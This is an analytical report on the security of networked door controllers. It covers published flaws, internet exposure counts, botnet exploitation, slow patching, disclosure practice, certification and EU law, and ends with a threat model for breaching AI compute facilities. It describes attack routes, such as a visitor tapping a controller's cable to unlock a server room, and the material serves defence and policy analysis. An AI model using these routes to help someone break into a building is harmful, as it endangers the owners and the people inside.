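Stockenreitner and Schober describe a common office layout with a public lobby, a guest area, a staff office area and a server room. The last three each have a controller, and the controllers share a network without adequate firewalls between them. They call this a very prominent issue in almost all the installations they have seen, from dormakaba and other manufacturers.

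Suppose a visitor is waiting alone in a guest area where the local controller is in an unlocked cupboard. The visitor connects a small computer to the controller's network cable. If the controllers accept commands from any machine, as dormakaba's did by default, the visitor can release the office door and then the server-room door.

| Stage | Where the visitor can go | Networks the visitor can use |
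|---|---|---|
| On arrival | Lobby and guest area | None |
| After reaching the cable | Lobby and guest area | Door network |
| After sending the commands | Lobby, guest area, office and server room | Door network |
| Inside the server room | Lobby, guest area, office and server room | Door network, and any network with an accessible connection in the server room |

The visitor can use their permission to enter one room to reach a network, and through it gain access to more rooms. Someone checking only the door policies would miss this route, because none of them allows a visitor into the office. Tsankov and colleagues model a building as spaces joined by doors. To represent this route, their model would also need links from each room to the networks whose cables are within reach there, and from each network to the doors that someone on it can open. A planner could then start with the lobby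 and keep adding reachable rooms and networks until there were no more to add.

If the guest area's controller were on a separate network, the visitor would gain control only of doors into an area they could already enter. The same would be true if the controllers accepted commands only from the management server and had no other flaw the visitor could exploit.

The attack works only if the visitor has time alone, the equipment is within reach and the controllers have a suitable weakness. A camera may also record it. Stockenreitner and Schober say the layout allows this route, but they do not report using it to enter a client's server room.

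Two people could carry out the attack together. In MeriTalk's coverage of the 2016 VertX flaw, Povolny, then at Trend Micro, described one person at a keyboard while another waits at the door. According to the same article, opening doors could expose data that people thought was safe because it was not on a network. An intruder who got in this way could physically reach a computer that has no network connection.

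Such an intrusion is both a cyberattack and a break-in, and each part depends on the other. However, organizations often make different teams responsible for each. A guard might notice a visitor lingering near a cupboard, and the IT department might notice an unfamiliar device, but neither observation would seem alarming enough to report to the other team. dormakaba was right that an attacker needs access to the customer's network, but in this building anyone invited to a meeting can get it.

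### Counting systems on the internet

Stockenreitner and Schober also looked for dormakaba controllers on two public search engines for internet-connected devices. They expected none but found a few dozen over several months. Most exposed both their login page and the interface that controls the doors. The researchers reported the controllers to dormakaba and wrote that it would be possible to open doors over the internet, though they do not describe trying.

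The controllers appeared in clusters, mostly in countries such as Spain and the Netherlands. Because of this, the researchers thought the most likely explanation was forgotten or misconfigured test systems, rather than mistakes by owners or installers. If so, some of the controllers may not have been connected to a real door. GCVE's *GHSA-58xh-r44m-24vv* (2026), a public record of the flaw in that interface, mentions the exposed devices, poor segmentation and missing internal firewalls.

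Modat's *Doors Wide Open* (2025) reports a far larger number, more than 49,000 exposed devices. Modat sells a platform that scans the internet and identifies products by distinctive features of their responses. Its researchers searched that platform in January 2025, focusing on systems used by companies and other organizations and leaving out devices in residential buildings. More than half of the systems they found were in Italy (16,678), Mexico (5,940) and Vietnam (5,035), while the United States had 1,966. This distribution may have more to do with a few popular products or installers than with how careful each country is.

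On one system, Modat's researchers could see and change employees' records, including their photographs. Other devices control vehicle entrances by reading license plates, and an attacker could add a plate to the list of permitted vehicles. But Modat does not report how many of the 49,000 devices would let a stranger do such things, so its headline claim that thousands of organizations are "physically vulnerable" goes further than the published evidence.

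An exposure count is the number of devices of a recognizable type that answered a request from the internet. It does not indicate whether those devices have strong passwords or up-to-date firmware, or whether they control important doors. It also omits products that the scanner cannot recognize and controllers that an attacker could reach only from inside a building. The number of vulnerable buildings could therefore be lower or higher than the number of exposed devices.

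Daigle's smaller survey, *Breaking into dozens of apartments in five minutes*, tested for default passwords in MESH, an entry system for apartment buildings that does not force anyone to change the password it comes with. He found 742 records of the system through an internet scanning service, or 659 addresses after removing duplicates. An automated check suggested that 89 of them, or 14%, still accepted the default password. Anyone who logged in could unlock the building's entrances.

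But many of the 659 records were old. Daigle put the vulnerable share at 43% among systems the scanning service had seen online in the past year. If nearly all 89 were in that group, it contained only about 200 systems, and more than two-thirds of the original records were out of date. His check counted any response without a "login failed" message as a success, so a few of the 89 could have been unrelated web pages. Neither percentage applies to Modat's total, which excludes residential buildings and covers many other products.

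Totals also depend on what researchers include. Censys' *New on the Map* (2026) cites a count of more than 16,000 exposed systems that use KNX, a building-automation standard for lighting, climate and door access. Many of these may not control a door, so adding them to Modat's figure would be misleading.

Even 49,000 is probably a small share of the world's door systems, given that Mercury alone says it has sold over 5 million controllers. The comparison is rough, because Modat also counted other kinds of equipment and one exposed management server may control hundreds of doors. Still, it suggests that most owners keep their controllers off the public internet. This supports the manufacturers' argument as it applies to distant attackers, but it doesn't show that the controllers are safe from a visitor in the guest area.

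## Which of these flaws attackers have used

Thousands of devices are exposed to attackers, but exposure counts don't show whether anyone has attacked them. There are four kinds of evidence about actual attacks, and news reports often confuse them.

| Evidence | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| A published flaw | The iSTAR command injection flaws of 2025 | An attack is possible under the conditions in the advisory |
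| A laboratory test that opens a door | Trellix's attack on a Mercury panel | The attack can reach the lock |
| A takeover of a real device for another purpose | UniFi consoles in 2026 | Attackers can find and control installed equipment |
| An intruder who walks through a door opened this way | No case in the reports on Linear eMerge or UniFi | Somebody found the method worth the trouble |

An attacker who takes over a door controller can usually open the door, but may be on another continent and want only the controller's internet connection.

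### The Linear eMerge E3

The Linear eMerge E3, which Nortek made and Nice now sells, has the longest public record of attacks of any door controller. Applied Risk's *I Own Your Building (Management System)* (2019) reports several flaws that the security company's researchers found in it in May 2018. One of them, CVE-2019-7256, lets an attacker inject commands without logging in. Applied Risk traced the firmware to the Korean company Sicunet. In 2016, another researcher had reported a way to run code on Sicunet's controllers without logging in.

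Applied Risk could not get Nortek to cooperate, so it published full details on 11 November 2019. It had found 2,375 eMerge controllers on the internet: 1,775 E3s and 600 of a different model, the 50P. It estimated that the E3 flaws could affect between 1,000 and 10,000 door locks. The lower figure would mean about one lock for every two E3s, so the estimate was very rough.

Less than three months later, attackers were trying to use the flaw. According to Dark Reading's *Attackers Actively Targeting Flaw in Door-Access Controllers* (2020), the security company SonicWall reported on 1 February 2020 that about 100 internet addresses were scanning for vulnerable controllers. SonicWall's firewalls were blocking tens of thousands of attempts a day. The attackers wanted the controllers for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines at once.

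Paganini (2020), in *Attackers are hacking NSC Linear eMerge E3 building access systems*, wrote that hackers had "already compromised more than 2,300" E3s. That number probably comes from Applied Risk's count of exposed controllers, which also included the 50P. SonicWall had counted attempted attacks, so neither figure shows how many succeeded.

Official recognition took another four years. In *Nice Linear eMerge E3-Series* (2024), an advisory from 5 March 2024, CISA gave CVE-2019-7256 a score of 10.0 and told owners to update the firmware. On 25 March, CISA (2024) added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active exploitation. US civilian agencies must fix listed flaws by a deadline, which for this one was 15 April, according to GCVE's *CVE-2019-7256* (2024).

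### Door controllers in a Chinese botnet

In September 2024, FBI, CNMF and NSA's *People's Republic of China-Linked Actors Compromise Routers and IoT Devices* (2024) described a more serious use of the flaw. The advisory lists CVE-2019-7256 among the flaws that Integrity Technology Group relied on. This Chinese company had managed a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under common control, since mid-2021. In June 2024 the botnet contained more than 260,000 devices, nearly half of them in the United States.

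The advisory's figures suggest that the botnet contained few door controllers, although it does not count them separately. Only about 3,900 of the devices had ARM processors, the type in the E3s that Applied Risk tested. If all E3s use ARM, the botnet cannot have contained more than about 3,900 of them that month, and many other small devices also use ARM. The advisory's list of flaws combines those used to recruit devices with those used to attack further victims, so it does not prove that any E3 was in the botnet at that time.

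Soon after the advisory, a search by the security firm VulnCheck found only a handful of real E3s that still had the flaw, Baines reports in *Following the Trail of Flax Typhoon to Uncover Newly Discovered Vulnerabilities*. The search returned nearly 12,000 results, but roughly 10,000 were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

During that work, another company published attack code for a new command injection flaw in the E3, CVE-2024-9441. Baines knew of no confirmed attacks that used it. CISA's *Nice Linear eMerge E3* (2025) describes a command injection flaw in versions up to 1.00-07, one version beyond the range in the 2024 advisory.

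### UniFi consoles in 2026

US government sources confirm that attackers have exploited the UniFi OS flaws that Bishop Fox combined to gain root access. NIST's *CVE-2026-34908 Detail* shows that CISA added one of the login-gateway flaws to its list of exploited flaws on 23 June 2026, about a month after Ubiquiti disclosed it. CISA added the other two the same day, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Ubiquiti Vulnerabilities in Attackers' Crosshairs*. Federal agencies had three days to act, compared with three weeks for the E3.

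The list confirms which flaws attackers have used, but not what the attackers wanted. SecurityWeek cites users who reported that attackers had created administrator accounts on their devices, probably before Ubiquiti released its fix. The accounts all had the same username, and the attacks appeared to be automated.

In an authorized test that began on 31 August 2026, OffSeq used the gateway flaws to get into a client's internet-facing UniFi device and found that an intruder was already there. The intruder had added false administrator accounts on 17 June and 9 July, both with names that resembled Ubiquiti's support staff. On 27 June the intruder had also installed an implant, a hidden program that ran as root and restarted after every reboot. It could download other programs, change firewall rules and collect passwords from passing traffic.

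OffSeq thinks a single skilled intruder was probably responsible, because the same internet address is linked to both the implant and the false accounts. It could not establish how the intruder first got in. The published flaws are the obvious candidate, since the device was exposed and the first account appeared 27 days after their disclosure, but a stolen password or another flaw could also explain the break-in.

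OffSeq does not report that anyone unlocked a door or added a badge, and the functions it found in the implant all concern computers and network traffic. Its findings are good evidence that a takeover occurred, but not that the attackers were interested in the building.

### Why attackers want building devices

A door controller can be useful to criminals who never visit the building. It is always on, it uses its owner's internet connection, and the owner rarely checks which programs it is running. According to the FBI, CNMF and NSA, botnet operators can use such devices to hide their identities, flood a target with traffic or attack other networks. The Chinese botnet's software included a tool for attacking computer networks through the hijacked devices.

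Cameras offer attackers the same advantages. SecurityInfoWatch's *Hunt.io Research Highlights Remote Access Risks for IP Camera Deployments* (2026) reports on research that documented the compromise of more than 14,000 IP cameras. It highlights the risks of two common ways to view a camera remotely: port forwarding, in which the owner's router passes outside connections to the camera, and a connection service run by the manufacturer.

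Black Lotus Labs, a research team at the network company Lumen, found cameras and video recorders in a botnet of more than 200,000 devices. The team attributes the botnet to Flax Typhoon, a Chinese state group that the FBI also links to Integrity Technology Group's activity. In April 2026, TechRadar reported that ten countries had warned that Chinese state-sponsored groups use such botnets to hide their location and steal data.

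For these purposes, a camera and a door controller are almost interchangeable. This would explain why attackers scanned the whole internet for E3s, regardless of which doors they controlled. The two devices differ more for attackers interested in a particular building, because a camera also shows them who is inside.

### The lack of reported break-ins

None of the reports on eMerge or UniFi describes an intruder entering through a door opened by a network attack. Google said it had no evidence of malicious use of the flaw that Tomaschik found in its doors. However, most of these reports come from people who investigate malware and network traffic, and they might not hear of such a burglary even if it were in a police file or court record.

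One possible reason such break-ins are rare is that there are easier ways in. A thief can follow an employee through a door, steal a badge or break a window. Hacking the controller takes technical skill, and afterwards somebody still has to go to the door and risk being caught. A botnet operator, by contrast, can profit from hundreds of controllers remotely.

The other explanation is that these break-ins happen but nobody recognizes them. Trellix's program opened a door without the server receiving any event, and Williams notes that the UniFi attack leaves no trail of failed logins. Evidence can also disappear without anyone altering the door log. Some of the Chinese botnet's programs deleted themselves, and the FBI, CNMF and NSA note that restarting a device may remove malware that exists only in memory. A technician who restarts a faulty controller after a burglary might accidentally destroy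 the best evidence.

OffSeq's case gives some support to both explanations. The intruder had been on the device for almost eleven weeks when a test revealed the implant, so a takeover can go unnoticed for a long time. But the intruder left dated records of the false accounts and logins despite having root access, which shows that attackers do not always erase the evidence even when they can.

How much the silence proves depends on how often a break-in of this kind would become public. Suppose investigators trace one in 100 to the controller, and owners disclose one in ten of those. Each break-in then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming known. After 1,000 break-ins, the chance that the public has heard of none is:

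0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

If investigators traced half of the break-ins that used these flaws, and owners disclosed half of those traced, the chance that none of 20 break-ins became public would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Nobody knows the real rates, but they probably depend on what the intruder wanted.

The lack of reported thefts by this method probably means that few thieves use it. Even if a thief alters the log, the owner will notice missing equipment, and an investigator who finds no damage and no badge record has a reason to examine the door system. A spy who copies data or plants a listening device may leave nothing missing, so there may be no investigation. The lack of reported cases is therefore very weak evidence that this kind of spying is rare.

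### What the 1.4% figure measures

Attackers are known to use only a small share of all disclosed flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November, and that the exploited share remained steady at about 1.4%. This figure does not mean that any given flaw in a door controller has a 1 in 70 chance of ever being used.

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, explains the calculation behind VulnCheck's figure for the first half of the year:

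share = flaws newly recorded as exploited ÷ flaws published in the same period

There were 495 newly exploited flaws in those six months. Some had been published earlier, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. The share therefore compares the number of flaws newly exploited in the period with the number newly published, and does not measure the fraction of a fixed group of flaws that attackers eventually use.

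The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall even while attacks increase. Compared with the previous six months, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10%, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. VulnCheck attributes most of this year's surge in published flaws to AI-assisted searches. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of exploited flaws, chooses not to calculate the share, partly because more organizations can now issue CVE numbers.

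Counts of exploited flaws vary by source. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026. Zero Day Clock, which includes older flaws, counts 674 over the same number of months. CISA's list omits many flaws that other researchers have seen attackers use. According to VulnCheck, it included only 27 of the 66 flaws in the advisory on the Chinese botnet when the advisory came out.

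Even a perfect count would be a poor guide to the risk at one valuable building. A third of the flaws in Garrity's count were in software for managing websites, which attackers often target in bulk. The count also treats a flaw that attackers used once the same as one they used on 100,000 devices. And an intruder needs only one flaw that works. If a door system had 20 flaws, each with an independent 1.4% chance of exploitation, the chance that attackers would use at least one of them somewhere would be:

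1 − 0.986^20 ≈ 25%

The risk to this particular building could be much higher or lower than the average suggests, because attackers choose targets in different ways. A botnet operator starts with a flaw and looks for any device that has it. Someone who wants to enter a particular data center finds out which controllers it uses and then looks for a flaw in them, possibly one that nobody has published. If bribing a guard is easier, the intruder may not need a flaw.

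Targeted attacks are also less likely to appear in the count. VulnCheck detects some exploitation by running its own vulnerable machines and watching for attacks on them. An intruder who connects a laptop to a controller's cable in a guest area sends nothing to those machines, so the attack could succeed without adding to the number of known exploited flaws.

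## Why door controllers stay vulnerable after disclosure

Attackers can read about a flaw in a door controller on the day it becomes public, but the controller stays vulnerable until somebody updates or replaces it. A phone usually downloads updates from its manufacturer. New firmware for a door controller may have to pass through a partner company and a contractor, and a technician may have to install it on one controller at a time.

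### From the manufacturer to the door

The manufacturer first has to reach the companies that sell its controllers. When HID fixed the VertX flaw in 2016, owners could not download the new firmware themselves. According to Zero Day Initiative, HID sold these controllers through a "closed" channel of development partners and put the fix on a password-protected website for them. It told the partners through a newsletter and an email to the site's registered users. If a partner's only registered employee had left, the email might have gone unread.

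The partner then has to check that the firmware works with its own software and tell its customers. Genetec published instructions for VertX owners a week after the public advisory. In the Mercury case, Genetec's notice came 14 days after CISA's advisory, which Trellix dates to 2 June 2022, and Keri's came after 20 days. A partner can also speed up the process. Carrier, which had not written the flawed Mercury firmware, helped Trellix take the findings to HID Mercury.

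The different brand names confuse even people who follow security news. The Hacker News first attributed the Mercury flaws to Carrier's LenelS2 in *Industrial Access Control System from Carrier* (2022) and later corrected the article to name HID Mercury as the manufacturer.

Owners may also need an integrator to get updated firmware. CISA told owners of LenelS2 panels that the firmware was in the LenelS2 Partner Center and that they should ask a Carrier channel partner for instructions. An owner with a maintenance contract can call the integrator. If the contract has lapsed or the integrator has closed, the owner may have nobody to ask, and even Trellix's researchers had trouble reaching a contractor.

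Finally, somebody has to install the fix. Genetec's *ZDI-16-223* (2016) describes two procedures for VertX and Edge controllers. The newer EVO line needed an ordinary firmware upgrade. On the older line, the technician had to confirm that the controller was running recent enough firmware, log in as root, stop the discovery service, replace one file by hand and restart the service. If this took 20 minutes per controller, a campus with 60 controllers would need 20 hours, and any controller the technician missed would remain vulnerable.

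Installing the new version may not be enough to secure the system. Stockenreitner and Schober advise dormakaba's customers to ask their partner whether an update requires manual steps afterwards, and whether the partner has followed the latest version of the manufacturer's hardening guide. An owner who checks only the version number could wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

### Four disclosures compared

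The time between a researcher's report and publication ranged from about a month to almost two years. In all four cases, owners still had work to do when the flaws became public.

| Product | Reported | Made public | Fix on that date | What the owner still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HID VertX and Edge | 25 February 2016 | 28 March 2016, after 32 days | Available through partners | Get the patch from a partner and, on older models, replace a file by hand |
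| Software House IP-ACM | 19 July 2017 | 18 December 2017, after 152 days | None for existing hardware | Keep attackers off its network, then replace it |
| HID Mercury | Before 23 May 2022 | 2 June 2022 | Four of eight flaws already fixed without CVEs; sources differ on one other | Identify the board and get firmware from a partner |
| dormakaba exos and controllers | 2 April 2024 (first attempt) | 26 January 2026, after 664 days | Many fixes in routine releases, but no mutual TLS for the K5 | Update, complete the manual steps and replace K5 controllers |

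The VertX fix was quick partly because it involved only one service. The IP-ACM case took longer and produced no patch. Tomaschik writes that Software House acknowledged his findings on 29 August 2017 and said it could fix only new products. His 90-day deadline passed in October, and he published two months later.

Sources differ on whether a patch existed for CVE-2022-31486, the Mercury command injection flaw that requires a login. Trellix marked it "no patch", but CIRCL's *CVE-2022-31486* (2022), a database record that Carrier supplied on 6 June 2022, lists firmware versions without the flaw. The manufacturer may have finished the firmware after Trellix prepared its list. An owner who relied on Trellix would have thought there was nothing to install, while one who relied on the record might have asked for a version that the partner did not yet offer.

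dormakaba's delay had several causes. SEC Consult found the first flaws on 18 March 2024 and wrote twice to the company's security address without an answer. Other departments then replied that they did not deal with Austrian customers, although the problem was global. The researchers could not submit their findings securely until 12 April. dormakaba confirmed all of them on 7 May, but several requests for news went unanswered that summer.

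Some of the delay came from the research itself, as SEC Consult reported new critical flaws in the K7 in November 2024 and was still adding findings in January 2025, about a year before publication. dormakaba told heise that it had closed the flaws gradually through standard releases and had tested the changes with selected customers. Field tests make sense for equipment that could lock people out of a building, but they don't explain the unanswered messages.

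### Why owners keep old controllers

The K5 cannot use mutual TLS, the main remedy for its unprotected command interface, so Stockenreitner and Schober recommend replacing it as soon as possible. Replacing it means buying new hardware and taking doors out of service, even though the old controller still opens doors for authorized people.

A survey by Mercury suggests that owners prefer to replace equipment gradually. According to Lagonsin, 82% of the 561 respondents said compatibility with older and newer equipment mattered in their planning, and 69% called interoperability critical when buying controllers. Gradual replacement saves money, but it leaves the oldest controllers running alongside the new ones.

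The respondents seemed to care about security. In the survey, 86% said their organizations worked to keep up with changing standards for cybersecurity and data protection, and 74% said that coordinating cybersecurity and IT had become more complex. Even so, the share who said their controllers lacked cybersecurity features had risen from 21% to 32% in a year.

Mercury sells controllers, so it has an interest in the survey's result. Some respondents may have one too. *Cybersecurity gap widens in access control controllers* (Sugue, 2026) reports that they included access control administrators and systems integrators, and integrators may earn money from upgrades. The survey measured opinions and did not examine any controllers or count how many ran outdated firmware.

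The two surveys are also only loosely comparable, and some of the 11-point rise between them may come from asking people in different countries. SecurityWorldMarket's *Mercury report reveals new trends in access controller technology* (2025) describes the previous survey as covering just over 450 people in North America and Europe, while the 2026 survey was worldwide. If both had been random samples of the same population, a rise of 11 points would be convincing, because chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 5 points.

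### How long researchers should wait

Manufacturers often ask researchers to delay publication until owners have had time to update. This is reasonable for door controllers, because updates take a long time to reach them and an advisory helps attackers immediately. Applied Risk published full details of the Linear eMerge flaws without the manufacturer's cooperation, and attackers were scanning for the controllers within three months.

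Suppose 1,000 buildings have a flawed controller. The manufacturer includes a fix in a routine release without announcing the flaw, and each year half of the unpatched buildings install it. An advisory on the first day would expose all 1,000 buildings to attackers who read it, while one published two years later would expose only 250. dormakaba's approach resembled this, and SEC Consult told owners that chances were high their devices were already up to date.

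The calculation assumes that owners install updates without knowing why they matter. One of SEC Consult's test controllers had never received the update that stopped outsiders from downloading stored PINs. A routine release gives owners little reason to pay for a technician's visit.

Even if a manufacturer doesn't disclose a flaw, a skilled attacker can still find it independently or by comparing the old and new firmware to see what changed. Bishop Fox used this kind of comparison to work out the UniFi OS flaws, although Ubiquiti had already disclosed them.

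Mercury fixed four flaws without CVEs, so an owner who used CVE lists to decide which panels to update would have found none of them. One of the flaws later received a score of 9.1. Owners who kept the old firmware were taking a risk that only the manufacturer, and perhaps some of its partners, knew about.

Delaying disclosure is hardest to defend when the manufacturer cannot fix the existing hardware. Waiting longer would not have produced a patch for the IP-ACM, and owners had no reason to isolate or replace it until they learned of the problem. K5 owners could likewise have turned on IPsec or planned a replacement in 2024 had they known.

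Researchers can also publish a warning without releasing the attack code. Tomaschik named the product, described the weakness and told owners to keep attackers off its network, but withheld his attack program because the flaw remained. Withholding the program works best when an attacker would still have to do something difficult, such as extracting a key from firmware. It would have protected dormakaba's customers less well, because anyone who learns that a controller accepts commands without a login already knows most of the attack.

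For such a flaw, the manufacturer could warn customers privately before publication. dormakaba had several thousand affected customers, so a warning would probably have leaked, but customers would still have had a head start. A deadline like Tomaschik's also seems better than an open-ended delay. The researcher can extend it if the manufacturer has a credible date for a fix, and the manufacturer knows the flaw will not stay secret indefinitely.

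### What an approved product has passed

Most buyers can't test a controller themselves, so they may rely on certification. The Mercury panel that Trellix studied was on the Approved Products List of the General Services Administration, the US agency that manages many federal buildings. After finding the flaws, Trellix warned that such labels "do not necessarily connote rigorous testing or auditing".

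The tests behind the list show how a vulnerable panel could pass. GSA's *Physical Access Control Systems (PACS) Functional Requirements and Test Cases (FRTC)* (2025) describes a laboratory that presents smart cards to a complete door system and checks whether it accepts the valid ones and rejects the others. Some cards have everyday faults, such as an expired certificate. Others simulate an attack by a well-funded adversary, for example with an altered photograph or a certificate copied from someone else's card. The laboratory also introduces faults in the chain of certificates used to verify a card.

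Beyond the cards, the system must be able to check whether a card's certificate has been revoked within the previous six hours, and must log who added or removed each person. Components that use cryptography need a separate federal certification, FIPS 140-3, but it covers only the cryptographic module. A product can still misuse a sound module, as the IP-ACM did with its shared key.

These tests are useful because a system that accepts copied cards is insecure even if its firmware is well written. But GSA states that the evaluation "focuses solely on functional testing". A vulnerable panel could pass every card test, because Trellix's attack began with the panel's network name, which no card can change.

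GSA listed the panel under an earlier version of the tests, which had a similar purpose. GSA (2021), a document on a shorter version of the process, describes testing for conformance and compliance with standards. But in December 2020, GSA promised "rigorous security vulnerability and interoperability testing" on its public *Approved Products List* page. A buyer who read that could reasonably have assumed that someone had tried to break into the panel over a network.

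GSA's *FIPS 201 Evaluation Program* page says that manufacturers sign their own statements about their supply chains and can sign another in place of detailed test reports on card readers. The agency that buys a system, not GSA, must decide whether its deployment meets the agency's security needs.

When someone finds a problem in a GSA-listed product, the manufacturer has 30 days to correct it if the impact is high, 90 days if it is moderate and a year if it is low. A security problem has a high impact if it could let the wrong person into a highly restricted area, as the Mercury flaws could. If the manufacturer misses the deadline, GSA moves the product to a list of removed products.

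Removal can also have more routine causes. GSA's *Removed Products List* shows that GSA removed two systems in 2022 because they lacked approval under a particular version of the tests. In June 2022, as the Mercury flaws became public, GSA's laboratory was changing contractors and had paused new applications and system updates. A partner seeking approval for a patched version during the pause would have had to wait. GSA announced the laboratory's reopening on 20 July.

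### Federal buildings after GAO's 2014 report

Approving a door system before purchase doesn't ensure that anyone maintains it afterwards. *Federal Facility Cybersecurity* (2014), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that nobody at the Department of Homeland Security was assessing or addressing cyber risk to building and access control systems in the nearly 9,000 federal facilities the department protected. Responsibility for systems in the same building could also be divided, which complicated the problem. The General Services Administration or a private landlord might own the heating controls, while the agency renting the space owned the door system and had to protect it.

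GSA had assessed building control systems in about 500 of its 1,500 protected facilities. GAO reviewed 20 of the 110 assessment reports. In five of them, GSA had checked whether a device required a login but not whether it enforced strong passwords. The dormakaba controllers that accepted the factory password would have passed such a check. GAO cautions that its findings from these reports do not apply to every assessment.

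Federal agencies also reported very few incidents. According to the recommendations page for GAO's *Federal Facility Cybersecurity*, DHS received reports of 851 incidents involving industrial control systems, which include door systems, between fiscal year 2010 and August 2014, and only one came from a federal agency. DHS's guidance had not specified that agencies should report such incidents, so the low number is a poor measure of how often they happened. DHS clarified the guidance on 1 October 2014, partly because of GAO's questions.

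GAO recommended that DHS develop a strategy for these risks, that GSA assess them fully, and that the committee that sets physical security standards for civilian federal buildings add cyberattacks to its list of threats. DHS and GSA agreed.

GAO's later report *Federal Building Security* still found that oversight of federal door systems was limited. It recommended that the White House budget office determine how far agencies had got in introducing the systems, then monitor their progress regularly. The recommendation concerned adoption more than cyber risk, but if the government did not know how many agencies had installed the required systems, it was unlikely to know how many controllers had current firmware.

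### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

GSA's list guides federal purchases, while the EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes duties on companies that sell connected products in the EU. The EU's *Annex III Important Products with Digital Elements* (2024) lists access control readers as Class I "important" products, alongside identity management systems. *CRA Standards Unlocked* (2026), a presentation by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, quotes a 2025 regulation that extends this category to systems controlling people's access to "physical locations". Controllers and management servers therefore appear to belong in it too.

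The Act entered into force in December 2024, and its text as adopted sets three dates for its duties:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the organizations that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report exploited flaws and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including secure design and security updates |

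The Act's reporting duty applies only when a manufacturer learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product. The manufacturer must then warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours, even if the product was sold before the Act. Dormakaba says it knows of no such cases for its products, so the duty would not have shortened the wait for SEC Consult's findings.

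The duties that begin in 2027 address the earlier delays more directly. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, manufacturers may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must supply it in a secure default configuration and be able to correct flaws through security updates, which should install automatically where applicable. A controller that accepts unlock commands from any machine until an installer turns on authentication would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for a secure default configuration.

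The default configuration rule has an exception for tailor-made products if the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise. Some sellers may try to rely on this exception because integrators design each door system for a particular building. The argument seems weak for controllers, which are standard products that many customers buy.

The Act also restricts silent fixes like Mercury's by requiring manufacturers to publish information about a flaw once they release a security update for it. In justified cases, they may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. A company that sells another firm's product under its own name counts as the manufacturer, so an OEM partner cannot simply refer its customers to the firm that made the board. Manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years.

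According to the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, manufacturers of Class I products can assess their own compliance, without independent testing, if they fully follow a harmonized European standard or common specifications, or hold a European cybersecurity certificate. As with GSA's list, the value of the assessment will depend on whether the standard requires testing the controller against network attacks.

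Apart from the reporting duty, the Act's requirements do not cover products placed on the market before 11 December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them later. A controller installed in 2026 could stay in use well into the 2030s without the Act ever requiring its manufacturer to supply a security update.

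## When a hacked door becomes a breach of a compute facility

An intruder who unlocks a server-room door over the network has not yet taken anything from the room. A hacked door leads to a breach of a compute facility only if five things are true:

1. The attacker can reach the door system.
2. Control of that system opens the doors that lead to the machines.
3. Somebody is on site to walk through them.
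4. Guards, cameras and inner barriers do not stop that person.
5. Being inside gives the attacker something that a network attack alone would not.

If each of these had a 50% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, all five would be true about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Some are probably much less likely than that for an ordinary thief, while several may be close to certain for a foreign intelligence service, so the overall probability depends heavily on who is attacking.

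### RAND's attackers and security levels

AI companies and their advisers often describe attackers using terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US research organization RAND on how to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts and sorted attackers into five classes by their people, time and money. They also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each intended to stop the matching class.

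They also estimated each class's chance of success with 38 kinds of attack. One kind is evading a physical access control system, for example by hacking its locks, alarms or cameras.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Budget for one operation | Attacker's chance of evading an access control system | Physical security at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur working for several days | Up to $1,000 | Up to 20% | The usual guards and barriers of a cloud data center |
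| SL2 | One professional working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Up to 20% | Entry for authorized people only, and a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Ten professionals working for several months, or an insider | Up to $1 million | Up to 20% | Frequent sweeps for intruders and routine sweeps for unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | 100 specialists working for a year with state support | Up to $10 million | 40–60% | More guarding, detailed logs of all access, and a ban on devices near the machines |
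| SL5 | 1,000 specialists working for years with state support | Up to $1 billion | More than 80% | Supervision of everyone who enters, and rigorous device inspections |

The percentages are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed widely about physical attacks. The estimates also account for whether an attacker would be willing to carry out the operation.

That may explain the low figure for criminal groups. Trellix's researchers took over a Mercury panel remotely, and dormakaba's controllers accepted commands from any machine by default. Ten professionals with $1 million would probably succeed against such equipment more than 20% of the time if they were willing to try. But RAND gives the same group a 60–80% chance of success through bribery, so it has good reason not to attack the controllers.

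### Reaching the door system

Tomaschik could forge unlock commands on Google's campus even though Google employs excellent engineers. Compute facilities may therefore be vulnerable too, although their operators may argue, with some justification, that they isolate their door networks and employ better engineers than an airport or a hospital does.

Isolation can also fail by accident. Operators of many classified networks run automated tests to check that the networks cannot communicate with the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. An office door system is unlikely to be tested as much, so its owner may never learn of a similar lapse.

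RAND did not include evading door systems among the kinds of attack it expected to change very quickly. That judgment now looks outdated, because much of the work of evading them is finding software flaws, and VulnCheck attributes most of 2026's surge in published flaws to AI-assisted searches.

### Opening the doors that matter

An attacker who takes over a door access system may still be unable to reach the machines. That system may control only the lobby and offices, while the server halls may have separate controllers. A mechanical lock on a cage or rack also stays shut whatever the software does.

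Extra checks at the server-room door, such as a fingerprint or PIN, do not stop an intruder who can command the relay.

Even a mantrap, a small space between two doors that normally cannot open at the same time, can depend on software. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft by a non-profit task force, turns part of RAND's top security level into detailed requirements. It proposes a mantrap at every entrance to the areas that hold the most valuable models, and also calls for multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect a second person.

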